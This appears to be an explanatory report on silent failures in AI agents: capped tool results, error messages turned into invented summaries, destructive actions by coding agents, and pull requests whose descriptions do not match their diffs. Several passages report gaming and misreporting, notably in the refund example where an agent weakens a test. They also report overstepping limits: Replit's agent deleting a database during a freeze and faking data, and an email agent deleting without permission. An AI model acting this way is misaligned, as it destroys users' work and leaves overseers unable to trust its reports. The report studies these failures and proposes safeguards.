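CMBAgent had its data files from the start, but an agent that looks up its own data also depends on what each database returns. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audits this in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. A request passes through a wrapper, which is code that presents the database to the agent as a tool, and then through the database's API. Either the wrapper or the API can drop information and still report success.

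The researchers sampled 63 resources, mostly biological databases. A coding agent read their documentation, release notes and bug reports, listed suspected gaps and wrote questions to test them. A second agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, answered the questions through ToolUniverse, and the coding agent judged whether each gap had appeared. The researchers then ran four more tests for each gap that had appeared and two more for each that had not. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

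Of the 91, 52 arose in a database's API and 25 in a wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38), followed by problems with searching, filtering and ranking (20). The researchers tested places where they already suspected a gap, so the total doesn't mean that nearly half of all lookups fail. Some of the 91 are features that exist only on a database's website, and those mislead people only if the agent hides the gap.

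Singh and colleagues call it silent amplification when an agent then turns a limited result into a stronger claim. EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000. An agent that writes "the records show" based on those 1,000 is also making a claim about the other 60,000. If it counts matches by counting the rows it received, every protein with more than 1,000 entries will appear to have exactly 1,000.

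A missing filter has a similar effect. The website of BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, lets visitors exclude models that cover multiple strains, but its API has no such option. An agent asked to exclude those models would still receive them through the API, and could easily report that the results leave them out.

Sometimes the data is complete and its meaning gets lost. ChIP-Atlas, a database about where proteins attach to DNA, reports a score calculated as

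score = −10 × log₁₀(q)

where q is the expected share of false positives among results at least that strong. A score of 20 means q = 0.01, and a score of 40 means q = 0.0001, so doubling the score makes q 100 times smaller. In one test, the agent took a score of 500 for a raw count. Expression Atlas similarly returns measurements of gene activity without their unit, which leaves the agent to guess.

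The agent generally reported obvious problems, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be cut off. A more capable model would probably avoid misreading the ChIP-Atlas score if it had the documentation. It would struggle more with BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, because the wrapper removes the fields that describe each genome's quality before the agent sees them. Singh and colleagues recommend that tools list their caps, missing functions and ranking rules in machine-readable form, so that the final answer can include these limits along with the data. They haven't tested whether this works.

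### Errors that turn into stories

The agent in the ToolUniverse cases received real data, but a scheduled job can build its report from an error message. Wu calls a failure "fail-plausible" when the system turns an internal error into coherent text that fits the context but is false. Wu's system ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu sorted its 22 incidents by how each error escaped notice, and four were fail-plausible.

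| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in the operating environment | 1 | Code works on the Linux development machine and breaks on the Mac that runs the jobs |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looks for a file in three wrong places and works without it for five days |
| Errors lost between components | 5 | A summary counts checks that failed but ignores checks that crashed, then reports that all is well |
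| Invented content | 4 | An evening digest announces a software release that never happened |
| Skipped steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never gets onto the schedule |

The invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" from the first section is the clearest example of fail-plausible. A nightly job uses a language model to extract the main points from about 290 notes, then makes a second model call to look for themes across them. One note contained a malformed character from a web page, and the software crashed while writing the request that included it. The adapter, which passes requests on to the models, received an incomplete request and returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

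Up to this point it was an ordinary error, and the script even logged it. But the logging function wrote to standard output, the channel that a program also uses for its results. In simplified form, the script did this:

```bash
log() { echo "$1"; }                # prints error text to standard output
points=$(extract_points "$notes")   # saves everything on standard output
```

When `extract_points` hit the error and called `log`, the second line saved the error text as if it were a list of main points. The next model call received error messages and an instruction to find themes in them, so trouble at a technology platform was a reasonable theme.

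The most important repair added four characters to the logging line, making it `echo "$1" >&2`, which sends the error text to a separate channel that the script doesn't save. Wu also had the software clean up malformed characters, but with that repair alone, the next error could have taken the same route. Wu therefore argues for fixing the path an error takes as well as the event that caused it.

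In another public post-mortem, a blog post from May, Wu (2026) describes a daily analysis job that never ran on schedule because nobody had run the command that adds a job to the Mac's schedule. Wu had built and tested the job and listed it as enabled. The program that installs scheduled jobs didn't verify that its installations had worked, and one checking script searched for only one of the two warnings that could have revealed the problem. The job left no log because it never started. It was due at 22:30 each night, and two of these times passed without a run before the user noticed, 48 hours later, that the analysis hadn't come. The system now compares its list of enabled jobs with the actual schedule, much as an end-state check compares records.

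People notice fairly quickly when a daily message doesn't arrive. The shortest silence lasted 13 hours, during which the user's messages got no reply. An agent had saved notes as `HEARTBEAT.md`, a filename the surrounding software reserves for a special purpose. Text in that file makes the model answer with a fixed acknowledgement, which another component removes before the reply is sent. The blocked backup went unnoticed for 60 days, probably in part because nobody reads a backup until they need it.

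Wu tested how far automatic checks could replace a person reading the output. The checks in place at the time would have fully caught none of the first 15 incidents. Checks added since then would now prevent a repeat of 13 of them. Wu therefore spends half an hour a week reading the system's messages as a user would. A language model that reviews each day's output has also found real errors, including made-up content, but it once reported a complete message as cut off.

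No independent annotator checked the five classes, so someone else might divide the incidents differently. The system mainly writes and sends summaries, so it has more chances to invent stories than an agent that only updates records. Wu may also read its output more attentively than most owners would. Readers can easily verify the mechanisms in the post-mortems, but the counts describe only this system.

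In *The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again*, the economist DeLong (2026) describes a similar failure on his computer. Every three hours, a script checked for new documents to email him, and a small local model, Gemma 4, reported the outcome. Twice one day it reported that there was nothing to send. The third time, it said that a detailed report on agent software had just been completed, and described the report's contents, including its bibliography. DeLong recognised the report, which had been there for about three weeks.

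DeLong asked Claude Opus 4.8 to investigate. According to Claude, the script had again returned "No new briefs to send", and the log held dozens of similar embellishments going back to June. DeLong adds that he can't be certain Claude wasn't also making things up. Nothing had gone wrong before the model ran, so cleaning up error messages wouldn't have prevented this. Claude suggested forwarding the script's own line to the user unchanged. That seems right wherever ordinary software already produces the sentence the person needs. Both systems use OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with different models and owners.

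### Showing how the agent got the number

An agent can't forward an analysis unchanged in the same way, because it has to translate a question into a query. The consultancy Thoughtworks gives an example from a healthcare platform it worked on. A clinical reviewer asked an agent for readmission rates (how often patients return to hospital) "for Medicare Advantage members with CHF" since January 2024. CHF is congestive heart failure, and Medicare Advantage is the version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, that private insurers run.

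The agent returned a believable number, but the reviewer found three mistakes. The agent included members of Original Medicare, which the government runs itself. It used an outdated list of diagnosis codes that left out newer codes for heart failure. It also started the date range a year too early. Thoughtworks' own evaluation missed all three mistakes because the query ran and the answer looked plausible.

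Suppose the agent had shown the query it ran, and it looked like this:

```sql
SELECT AVG(readmitted) AS readmission_rate
FROM medicare_stays
WHERE diagnosis_group = 'CHF'
  AND discharge_date >= '2023-01-01'
```

A reader who knows a little SQL, the language of most database queries, can see the wrong year in the last line. The insurance mistake is harder to spot because the error is a missing line. The outdated codes don't appear in the query, which contains only the label `'CHF'`. The list of codes for that label is stored in what Thoughtworks calls the semantic layer. That layer also lacked the information needed to tell the two kinds of Medicare apart, so the agent couldn't have written the missing line correctly.

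It would therefore help to expand such labels and place each part of the request beside what the query actually used. The details and figures here are invented:

| Item | What the query used |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage members | All Medicare members; no field for plan type |
| Heart failure | Code list from 2022; a newer list exists |
| Since January 2024 | Discharges from 1 January 2023 |
| Meaning of readmission (assumed) | Return to any hospital within 30 days |
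| Stays counted | 9,600, of which 2,112 led to a readmission |
| Missing data | 140 stays left out because they had no discharge date |
| Source | Claims database, last updated 2 October 2026 |

The answer in this example is 2,112/9,600, or 22%. If the correct group had 1,900 stays and 380 readmissions, the right answer would be 20%, and nobody could tell which was right from the percentages alone. But an analyst who knows that the insurer has roughly 2,000 such stays would question a count of 9,600, even without reading the rest.

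Most of the right-hand column should come from ordinary software that reads the executed query and the database's records. If the agent fills it in from memory, it might write "January 2024" because the user asked for that, even if the query covered a different period, and the table would be another completion report. The agent may still have to supply some rows where the request left it a choice, such as the meaning of readmission. Readers can object to an assumption if the agent states it, but the agent can state only the assumptions it has noticed. The agent that calculated the Hubble constant apparently hadn't noticed that its distances depended on an assumption.

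Thoughtworks proposes going further and having software test each stage before the analyst sees an answer. One test would require "Medicare Advantage" to become a filter on plan type. Another would compare the code list with the current official version and block the answer if they differed. This would catch the outdated list even if the analyst had never heard of it, but someone has to write and maintain a test for every definition that matters. Thoughtworks gives no figures on how many errors this approach prevents.

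### When the answer is nothing

An empty result needs even more explanation than a number because very different events can produce it. When a study's sponsor hasn't published any results, the website of ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical studies, shows "No Results Posted". In that case, the ToolUniverse wrapper returns a success status and an empty field. In another test, Singh and colleagues asked an agent for studies with violations of FDAAA 801, a US law on reporting trial results. The agent searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" and found nothing because the register's search term is "FDAAA 801".

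Wu's blocked diagnostic tools also returned nothing during the 60-day backup failure. Wu has since changed them to record error messages separately and to label a refusal as a refusal. The same can be done for other empty results:

| What happened | What the reader should see |
|---|---|
| The search covered everything and nothing matched | "0 matches in 61,000 entries" |
| The agent used the wrong search term | "0 matches for 'FDAAA 801 violations'" |
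| The study exists but has no published results | "Study found, no results posted" |
| The system refused access | "Access denied, nothing searched" |

Only the first row justifies saying that something doesn't exist. The second is the hardest to catch, because the software worked and the reader has to know which term the register uses. One easy test is to run the same kind of search for a record that certainly exists. If an agent can't find a study known to have violated the law, its "no violations found" is very weak evidence.

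Wu applies the same idea to automatic checks by deliberately introducing the fault that a check should detect. In one trial, a new check did not detect the fault. Investigating this failure revealed 67 existing checks that had been running empty strings of code for months and passing every time.

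## Data destroyed by coding agents, and what previews and rollback can do

An analyst who distrusts an agent's percentage can usually rerun the query, but not if the agent has deleted the data. In July 2025, two coding agents destroyed their users' data within days of each other, and both users published accounts of what happened.

### Replit's agent and the contacts database

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent nine days building an app on Replit, where users describe the software they want and an agent writes it. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. He posted about it on X every day, so part of the record dates from before anyone knew how the project would end.

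TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Jason Lemkin's post from day 8, complaining that the agent kept hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports and had lied about a unit test. He told the agent to freeze the code. On day 9 he found that the live database was empty. According to his company's site, SaaStr, it had held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies.

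Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze. The agent answered yes and wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. It also wrote that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

| What the agent told Lemkin | Other evidence |
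|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database | Lemkin found the records missing, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
| It had ignored his instructions | Lemkin says he had warned it eleven times in capital letters |
| It had panicked at empty query results | None outside the agent's own account |
| A rollback could not recover the data | False, since the rollback worked |

A language model asked why it did something writes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, and Lemkin's question already contained the accusation. To test this, one programmer in a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces suggests inventing a history and asking a model to explain it; the model will give reasons for things it never did. SaaStr and several news reports still repeat the panic as the known cause. A log of the agent's commands and their results would be much better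 evidence of whether the queries came back empty.

The deletion was obvious once Lemkin opened the project, because the contact list was empty. The fake data was a silent failure, since an app full of plausible records looks as if it works. The false statement about rollback was also a silent failure, and it could have done the most damage, because Lemkin would have lost recoverable data if he had believed it. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

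The agent also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, which would have misled Lemkin whatever the reason for it. SFist (2025) describes the fabricated data as an attempt to cover up the deletion, but this is doubtful because Lemkin was complaining about fake data before he discovered that the real records were gone. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) also lists the fictional people as a separate error.

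### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who isn't a programmer, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move its contents to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent told him it would create that folder and then move the files. It ran the command to create the folder, treated the command as successful and started moving the files.

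Gupta could see that something was wrong because his desktop had no new folder and the old one was empty. He asked the agent to reverse the moves. It searched for a folder that wasn't there, then wrote, "I have lost your data." The attempts to reverse the moves reportedly failed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Luckily, Gupta had been working in a folder he had set up for experiments.

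The empty folder was easy to see, but the agent had already failed silently by relying on a folder without checking that it existed. It is less certain why the files vanished. The agent guessed that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". Gupta's analysis builds on that guess, and he says he wrote it with AI help and knows almost nothing about Windows commands.

According to that analysis, the Windows command `move` does two jobs. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes inside it. If nothing has that name, the file itself takes the name. With three files and no folder called "new", this would happen:

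```text
move budget.xlsx "..\new"    budget.xlsx becomes a file called "new"
move notes.txt   "..\new"    notes.txt becomes "new" and replaces the budget
move photo.jpg   "..\new"    photo.jpg becomes "new" and replaces the notes
```

Only the photo would survive. Readers in the frontpage discussion questioned this explanation. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file, which is what the agent's first `move` command would have attempted, and that it normally asks before overwriting anything. Another pointed out that one file should have been left at the end, but the session's output showed none. The mechanism is therefore unsettled, although nobody disputes that the files disappeared.

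A check after each command would have helped, whatever the mechanism was. The obvious check is the exit code, a number that a command returns when it ends, where zero means success. It could have revealed a failed attempt to create the folder, but it wouldn't catch the three moves above, because each would run without an error and return zero despite doing the wrong thing.

It is safer to check the result. After creating the folder, the harness can list the parent folder and stop if the new one isn't there. To move 12 files, it can copy them, confirm that the new folder holds 12 identical files, and only then delete the originals. One reader also showed that ending the destination with a backslash makes `move` stop with an error if the folder doesn't exist.

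### Seeing the change before it happens

Lemkin had told Replit's agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, and the agent later reported ignoring that instruction. Gemini CLI gave Gupta a reasonable description of its plan, but the description assumed that every step would work. A dry run is more reliable than an instruction to the agent or the agent's own description, because ordinary software works out what a command would do and lists the changes without making them. If the agent has no permission to make the changes itself, it can't skip the preview.

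Software for managing cloud systems has some of the best previews. A company writes a text file describing the servers and databases it wants. Terraform, a widely used tool of this kind, compares the file with what exists and prints a plan of the changes needed to make the two match. Suppose someone asks an agent to encrypt the customer database. The agent changes one word in the file, from `false` to `true`, and the plan, slightly simplified, looks like this:

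```text
-/+ aws_db_instance.customers          (destroy, then create)
      storage_encrypted: false -> true   # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Amazon's database service can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would destroy the database and create an empty one with the same name. If the agent applied the change, it could truthfully report that the customer database is now encrypted, and a test that looked for an encrypted database called "customers" would pass. A diff of the text file would show only one changed word, but the "1 to destroy" in Terraform's plan reveals the problem. A harness can search for this automatically. It can let the agent produce any number of plans but require a person's approval for any plan that destroys something.

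Ordinary databases offer a similar preview through transactions, which group changes so that they all take effect or none do. Here an agent has to remove 14 duplicate contacts:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM contacts WHERE email IN (SELECT email FROM duplicates);
-- the database reports 1,206 rows deleted
ROLLBACK;
```

The count is far above 14, so `ROLLBACK` cancels the deletion. `COMMIT` would have made it permanent. Some databases can't roll back the deletion of a whole table, so an agent shouldn't have permission to delete one.

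A preview is only as reliable as the software's information about what exists. Fortune (2026) describes a user named Grigorev who asked an agent to clean up duplicate cloud resources. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified the live system and erased it. Grigorev restored the data with help from AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He later wrote that by letting the agent both make and execute the changes, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

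A correct preview can also go stale. Suppose an agent lists 40 inactive accounts for deletion at 10:00, and one of those customers places an order before a manager approves the list at 10:30. If the software deletes every account on the saved list, it deletes an active customer, but if it searches again, it may delete accounts the manager never saw. It should recheck each account on the saved list immediately before deleting it, and send any that have changed back to the manager. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if its own record of the system has changed since the plan was made, but it can miss a change that someone made by hand on the cloud provider's website.

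### Copies and snapshots

The software engineer Vanlightly notes that both agents broke something they couldn't fix, and argues that people therefore have to plan for repair in advance. Damage is easiest to repair when it affects only a copy. Replit's agent was supposed to be working on a development version of Lemkin's app, but Lemkin hadn't realised that Replit at the time used the same database for development and live data.

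Git keeps copies of code by storing each saved version of a project as a commit. An agent can work on a branch, a separate line of commits, which leaves the main version unchanged until someone merges the branch. Frequent commits also make mistakes easier to undo. In the frontpage discussion, a programmer describes how Claude deleted a source file, noticed, and ran an undo command that was technically the wrong one. It more or less worked because the agent had been told to commit after every command, so the last good version was one step back.

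Others warned that an agent can delete Git's history folder as easily as any other folder, so a second copy has to be kept somewhere the agent can't write. A sandbox, which confines an agent to one area of the computer, would not have saved Gupta's files, because they were inside that area.

Even a separate copy won't reveal every problem. For example, an agent's script that shortens phone numbers to ten digits might work on a test database that contains only American numbers, but cut digits off foreign numbers in the live database.

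Since live data has to change eventually, companies also need snapshots, which are saved copies of everything at one moment. The harness can take one just before the agent starts and store it out of the agent's reach. Someone should occasionally restore a snapshot to check that it works. Replit had snapshots before Lemkin's incident. According to its quick-start guide, as reported by The Stack, a rollback covers database changes and discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. Anyone who wants to investigate a failure should save the conversation before rolling back.

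Rollback works best when someone notices the problem quickly, so it is a poor remedy for silent failures. If an agent damages a shop's order database and the owner finds out ten minutes later, restoring a snapshot loses ten minutes of orders. If the owner finds out after three weeks, a full rollback would lose three weeks of orders to repair perhaps a dozen records. It would be better to restore the snapshot as a separate copy, compare it with the live database and bring back only the damaged records. If the shop keeps its snapshots for only 30 days, none from before the damage will remain after a failure as long as the 60-day one in Wu's system.

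### What Replit and Google changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes within 72 hours. Replit would automatically separate development and live databases and restrict the agent to the development database by default. Users would get a one-click restore and a planning mode for discussing changes without the agent making any. Masad also said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation, which Replit would now provide.

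Separating the databases is the most convincing of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Access to documentation should reduce false statements about rollback, but can't rule them out. SaaStr fairly objected that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze, since the agent can edit again as soon as the user leaves that mode. On 20 July, Lemkin had posted that the agent broke another freeze within seconds.

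SaaStr's assessment dates from 2025, soon after the announcement, so it is weak evidence about Replit in 2026. A customer can test the separation in a few minutes by adding a dummy record to the live database, asking the agent to delete it during development work, and checking whether the record is still there. The customer can also test the rollback by restoring a checkpoint of a throwaway project.

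It is less clear how much previews and rollback help in Google's tools. Osmani's *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks* lists a way to view diffs in a code editor, which helps when the agent rewrites code but may not help when a command moves files. Users have also reported losses with Antigravity, Google's newer coding environment. *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a post on Google's developer forum, says that the Undo button did not restore the files. The user wants the agent to read each file completely before opening it for writing, which suggests the cause, because opening a file for writing often empties it at once. Landymore's *Google’s AI Deletes User’s Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology* reports a Reddit user's claim that Antigravity wiped a whole drive. Both are unverified accounts by single users, so they can't show how often this happens, but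 they are a good reason to try Undo on a spare folder before relying on it.

### What rollback can't reach

Restoring a database doesn't undo emails or payments that have already been sent, and it can cause new mistakes. Suppose an agent correctly refunds 30 customers in the morning and damages the address list in the afternoon. Restoring the previous night's snapshot fixes the addresses, but the 30 refunds now appear as still due, and the agent pays them again on its next run.

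Many payment providers let a shop attach an identifier to each request and ignore a second request with the same identifier. If the shop builds the identifier from the order number, as in `refund-order-4471`, the repeated refund will match the first even after the rollback. The rollback would erase a random identifier stored in the database. The protection may be temporary, because some providers eventually delete old identifiers.

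Emails are easier to hold back because the software can queue them until someone has checked the rest of the run. Leaked information is harder to deal with because, as a reader in the frontpage discussion points out, closing a security hole doesn't recover what got out while it was open.

### Approving steps and approving results

Many agents ask for permission before they act because some actions can't be undone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings for when and how often it checks with the user. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that such permissions apply at the wrong level. People describe a task in ordinary language and software grants permission for individual operations, but the harm shows up in the outcome. A user might approve 47 operations, each sensible by itself, without seeing what they will do together.

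Huang's essay, which Tech Policy Press published in June, also applies this argument to regulation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify the level at which people should exercise it. A company could therefore show that someone had watched every step, even if that person couldn't see the result.

As a remedy, Huang points to tools that have users approve a desired end state before the agent writes any code, and to a Google DeepMind proposal that people should delegate a task only if software can verify its outcome. Huang thinks someone who can't formally specify the outcome has given the agent permission to act without really defining a task.

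The argument is sound, but Huang's cases are not the best support for it. Deleting a live database is dangerous by itself, and one enforced approval would have stopped Replit's agent. The same is true of an Amazon coding tool that, by Huang's account, chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment and caused a 13-hour outage. A researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her permission. Her instruction was clear enough, but no software enforced it. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent kept deleting emails until she shut down the process.

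A better example is a sequence in which every step looks fine. Suppose an agent has to move 1,206 contacts to a new table, and the user approves these operations one at a time:

1. Export the contacts to a file.
2. Load the file into the new table.
3. Switch the app to the new table.
4. Delete the old table.
5. Delete the exported file.

The export tool returns at most 1,000 rows, like the capped database searches in the previous section. Each operation succeeds and does what the prompt described, but after the fifth, 206 contacts no longer exist. If the harness first ran all five steps on a copy, it could compare the beginning with the end and show the user a single line:

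```text
Contacts: 1,206 -> 1,000   (206 missing)
```

This takes less of the user's attention than five prompts, and people who see many prompts may start approving them out of habit. The harness then has to repeat exactly the same steps on the live database, because the preview no longer applies if the agent does anything different. The harness should also compare individual records, since altering a record doesn't change the count.

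The DeepMind rule would exclude a lot of ordinary work if companies followed it strictly, because no software can verify that an email is tactful. A partial specification is still useful for such tasks. Someone who can't define a well-organised contacts database can at least require that the agent remove only the duplicates on an approved list.

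## Pull requests whose descriptions do not match their diffs

Programmers already use pull requests to approve changes before they take effect. A coding agent that works in the background usually submits one, and a person decides whether to merge it. By November 2025, a public collection called AIDev contained 932,791 pull requests by agents.

Pull requests suit agents for the same reasons they suit strangers who contribute to open-source projects. The agent works on its own branch, and ordinary software generates the diff. Each commit records an author and a date, and agents often leave other traces, such as a bot account or a co-author line. A reviewer who doesn't want the change can simply close the pull request, because nothing has reached the main version.

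These protections have limits. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) identified agents' work by such traces, but some agents leave none, so the paper describes the rest of its sample as primarily rather than exclusively human. Undoing a change after the merge has the same limits as any other rollback, although projects do it fairly often. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that projects reverted 6.1% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human pull requests.

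The status of a pull request can mislead people too. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent pushed a fix to a branch and reported that it was "already on that PR". Someone had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the merged version did not include it.

A pull request description is also a completion report. Reviewers who read it before the diff will tend to look for the changes it mentions.

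### Scoring 23,247 descriptions

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often descriptions and diffs disagree. They took 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents from AIDev, all from projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub, and gave each a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

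The scope signal compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type signal checks whether the diff changes the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type signal checks whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature". A score below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch.

Suppose a description mentions new tests but the pull request changes no test files. If that reduces the file-type signal to 0 and the other two signals are perfect, the score is 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6, just under the cutoff. A 0 for scope or task type alone gives 0.7, which passes. The score is therefore most sensitive to descriptions that mention the wrong kinds of file, and it does not measure what the code does.

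By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. "Accepted" in this table means that the project merged the pull request.

| Agent | Pull requests | Serious mismatch | Accepted despite mismatch | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
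| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

The true rate is probably higher than 1.7%. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the score flagged 54.8% of the clear mismatches they found. About 26% of its flags were false alarms. Correcting for both errors gives 406 × 0.742 / 0.548, or about 550 pull requests (2.4%). This estimate is rough because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 42 clear mismatches, 23 of which the score flagged. The researchers also chose the cutoff using hand-labelled pull requests, and the 1.7% excludes partial mismatches.

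They then classified 432 mismatches by hand, this time including partial ones. In 45.4%, the description included changes that the agent hadn't made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or boilerplate. Many of the 432 came from the flagged pull requests, and the score is good at detecting absent files, so the 45.4% may be too high for mismatches in general. The mix also varies by agent. Changes that were described but not made accounted for 74% of Copilot's mismatches, whereas Cursor's descriptions more often left something out.

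The data come from 2025 agents. Kraishan dates pull requests from the same 2,807 repositories from December 2024 to July 2025. Codex wrote 72% of the sample, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex during that period.

### Do mismatches cost acceptance?

Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched pull requests that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine reviewers' trust.

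Much of the gap in acceptance comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Projects merged only eight of those. Without Copilot, projects accepted about 62% of mismatched pull requests and 82% of the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20.

Some of Copilot's mismatches may have been unfinished drafts. An agent can open a pull request when it starts work, describe its plan and add the code later. If someone closes the pull request before then, the description lists changes that the diff lacks, even though nobody claimed the work was finished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs, the marker "[WIP]" (work in progress) and the phrase "I'm starting to work on it". They had evidently seen drafts like this, but they don't report how many.

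Projects also leave pull requests unmerged for reasons unrelated to trust. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, a 2026 analysis of 306 rejected fixes, found that fixes were most often rejected because they were no longer relevant, for example when another pull request had solved the problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent, and other research in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review.

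The merge times are less reliable. Gong and colleagues' breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 merged pull requests with a mismatch, and those took about 34 hours to merge on average. For the overall average to reach 55.8 hours, the other three must have averaged about five weeks. The extra 40 hours, which the paper describes as wasted, are waiting time, and the mismatched pull requests received fewer reviews and comments than the others.

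Mismatched descriptions were still linked to both outcomes after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. A bad description probably goes with a lower chance of acceptance, but the 52-point gap is a poor estimate of its effect.

### A study that found descriptions consistent

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) used the same collection and reached a more reassuring conclusion. It measured how similar each description was to its diff in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. Agents scored slightly higher on every measure. On CodeBERT similarity, which compares meaning, agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929.

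The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ogenrwot and Businge left out unmerged pull requests, which account for 291 of the 406 serious mismatches Gong and colleagues found. Among merged pull requests, Gong and colleagues found a serious mismatch in only about 0.6%.

Similarity is also a weak test of whether a description is accurate. Ogenrwot and Businge removed the plus and minus signs from the diffs before comparing the texts. An added test and a deleted test then look the same, so "adds a test for late returns" would score equally well for either. Gong and colleagues tried a similar model on their hand-labelled sample, and only 8% of the descriptions it flagged were actually mismatched.

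In a newer study, Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of coding agents' reports, and two or more in 23%. The 37% is much higher than Gong and colleagues' 1.7% mainly because Yang and colleagues checked each claim separately, while Gong and colleagues gave each description a single score. A description with nine accurate statements and one false one would usually pass under a single score. Most of the reports were also messages in a conversation, so the 37% isn't an updated rate for pull requests.

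### One pull request, line by line

Suppose a shop's customers complain that when they return two of the same item, they get their money back for only one. An agent opens a pull request with this description:

> Fix refunds for multiple items. Customers who returned two of the same item were refunded for only one. This corrects the total and updates the tests. All tests pass.

The diff, slightly shortened, is:

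```diff
--- a/shop/refunds.py
+++ b/shop/refunds.py
@@ -12,4 +12,4 @@ def refund_total(items):
     total = 0
     for item in items:
-        total += item.price
+        total += item.price or 0
     return total
--- a/shop/shipping.py
+++ b/shop/shipping.py
@@ -7,2 +7,2 @@
 STANDARD_RATE = 5
-FREE_SHIPPING_FROM = 50
+FREE_SHIPPING_FROM = 30
--- a/tests/test_refunds.py
+++ b/tests/test_refunds.py
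@@ -30,3 +30,3 @@ def test_two_coats():
     items = [Item("coat", price=40, quantity=2)]
-    assert refund_total(items) == 80
+    assert refund_total(items) > 0
```

Each pair of changed lines tells the reviewer something that the description doesn't.

| New line | Claim in the description | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `total += item.price or 0` | "corrects the total" | Counts a missing price as zero. The code still ignores the quantity, so two $40 coats bring a refund of $40 |
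| `FREE_SHIPPING_FROM = 30` | None | Orders from $30 now ship free, where the minimum used to be $50 |
| `assert refund_total(items) > 0` | "updates the tests" | Accepts any refund above zero, including the wrong one |

The claim that "all tests pass" is true only because the agent loosened the test that would have exposed the bug. Gong and colleagues' score would probably not flag this pull request, because the description mentions tests and a test file changed, the wording suits a bug fix, and the short text suits a three-line change.

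### Rules for a diff that people can review

The shipping change belongs in a separate pull request, even if the shop wants it. If the two changes are combined, the reviewer can't accept one and refuse the other, and reverting the refund fix later would also restore the old shipping rule. Limiting each pull request to one purpose avoids both problems. The evidence that mixing purposes causes errors is mostly indirect, but *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a clear case. An agent had to add one option to a program that writes tables, and a 24-line patch was enough. In another attempt, feedback from a second model acting as reviewer included a question about what would happen if a user also wanted to read such tables. The agent then added a reading function and removed an existing setting, and the 32-line patch failed the tests.

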